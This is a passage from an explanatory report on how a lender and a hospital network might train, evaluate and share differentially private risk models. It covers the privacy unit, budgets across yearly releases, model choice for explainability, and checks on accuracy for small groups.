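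The lender and the hospital network should both begin by asking who will be able to query the model. If the lender kept its model on its own servers, it could reasonably train it in the ordinary way, guard against overfitting, and run an attack test that scores each borrower separately. Sharing the model with the finance company changes that, because the company could copy or lose it. The lender could instead keep the model and score applicants on the company's behalf. The hospital network can't do the same if the clinics want their own copies. With 40 recipients, it should assume that the model will eventually become public.

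Practitioners next consider what membership in the training data would reveal. Being among the lender's 30,000 borrowers reveals little, but a loan-recovery model trained only on the 2,400 defaulters could reveal that someone defaulted. That group is also small enough that strict DP would reduce accuracy, so the lender should keep any recovery model in house and share only the default model. The hospital network's model covers all kinds of admission, so it can use a looser guarantee than a model for cancer patients alone would need.

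The privacy unit should be the person in both cases. The lender can combine each borrower's loans into one row before training. This is harder for the hospitals. Keeping only each patient's latest admission preserves all 1,800 deaths, since a patient who dies has no later admission, but drops 40,000 admissions that patients survived. The death rate in the data rises from 2% to 3.6%, and the model will overstate everyone's risk unless the network corrects for this with a death rate it already publishes. Choosing one admission at random for each patient avoids most of the distortion but loses some of the deaths.

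If a hospital network uses federated learning and each hospital protects only its own rows, a patient treated at two of the hospitals has a μ up to √2 times the stated figure. If the stated μ is 0.5, that patient's could be as high as 0.71, and an attacker who starts at even odds could be right 64% of the time instead of 60%. The network can avoid this by matching patients across hospitals before training, if the law allows it.

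Choosing a budget is worthwhile only after that, and the budget should cover every model the institution expects to release. If the lender will retrain each year for five years and wants an attacker with all five models to be right no more than 69% of the time, its total μ is 1. That allows a μ of about 0.45 a year, and this annual μ corresponds to an ε of a little under 2. If half of each year's μ goes to tuning, 0.39 remains for the final run. The hospital network plans a single release, so it can use its whole budget at once, but it should reserve some if it expects to update the model.

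The choice of model depends on the data and on the duty to explain decisions. PrivTab may rank the lender's applicants most accurately at this ε, but a private explainable boosting machine lets staff read the main reasons for a refusal from its curves. With PrivTab they would need a separate explanation method, and FinRegLab advises banks to check that such methods are reliable in their own setting. For a table of vital signs and test results, the hospitals should start with logistic regression, and use a larger network, pretrained on public data, only if they add ECGs or scans.

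The last step is to check the model, overall and for each group, against a minimum that staff wrote down before training. The lender might set a minimum number of defaulters among the 20% of applicants ranked riskiest. The hospitals might set a minimum share of deaths flagged when the model raises a fixed number of alarms, because AUC did not reflect a doubling of alarms in Tertulino's experiment. Both should compare the private model with what they would otherwise use, as the warfarin study did, and not only with a non-private model that they could not lawfully share.

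Checking whether differential privacy has made predictions worse is difficult for small groups. If the test data include only ten deaths among patients of one ethnic group, and the model flags about half of them, the measured share has a typical error of 16 percentage points. With 100 deaths, the error is 5 points. Hospitals therefore cannot detect a slight loss of accuracy from ten deaths, and should pool several years of test data before concluding that there was none.

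If no private model reaches the minimum, the institution can loosen the privacy budget up to a limit it fixed in advance, or keep an ordinary model in-house. A lender could also use the private model only to reconsider applicants its existing model has refused, an approach FinRegLab describes for new machine-learning models. The private model's mistakes could then lead to bad loans, but no applicant would lose a loan they would otherwise have received.

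### Deployments

No lender or hospital appears to have publicly documented using a DP-trained risk model on real applicants or patients. The closest examples are experiments on old records, such as Akkinepally and Sharma's test on LendingClub loans. The best-known working uses of DP are in published statistics, such as those from the US census.

Some institutions may use differentially private models without announcing it, since banks rarely publish details of their credit models and no regulator requires them to report an ε. But a hospital or lender that wants to adopt such a model early has no public record of how one performed over several years, how a supervisor reacted to it, or how much staff time it took.
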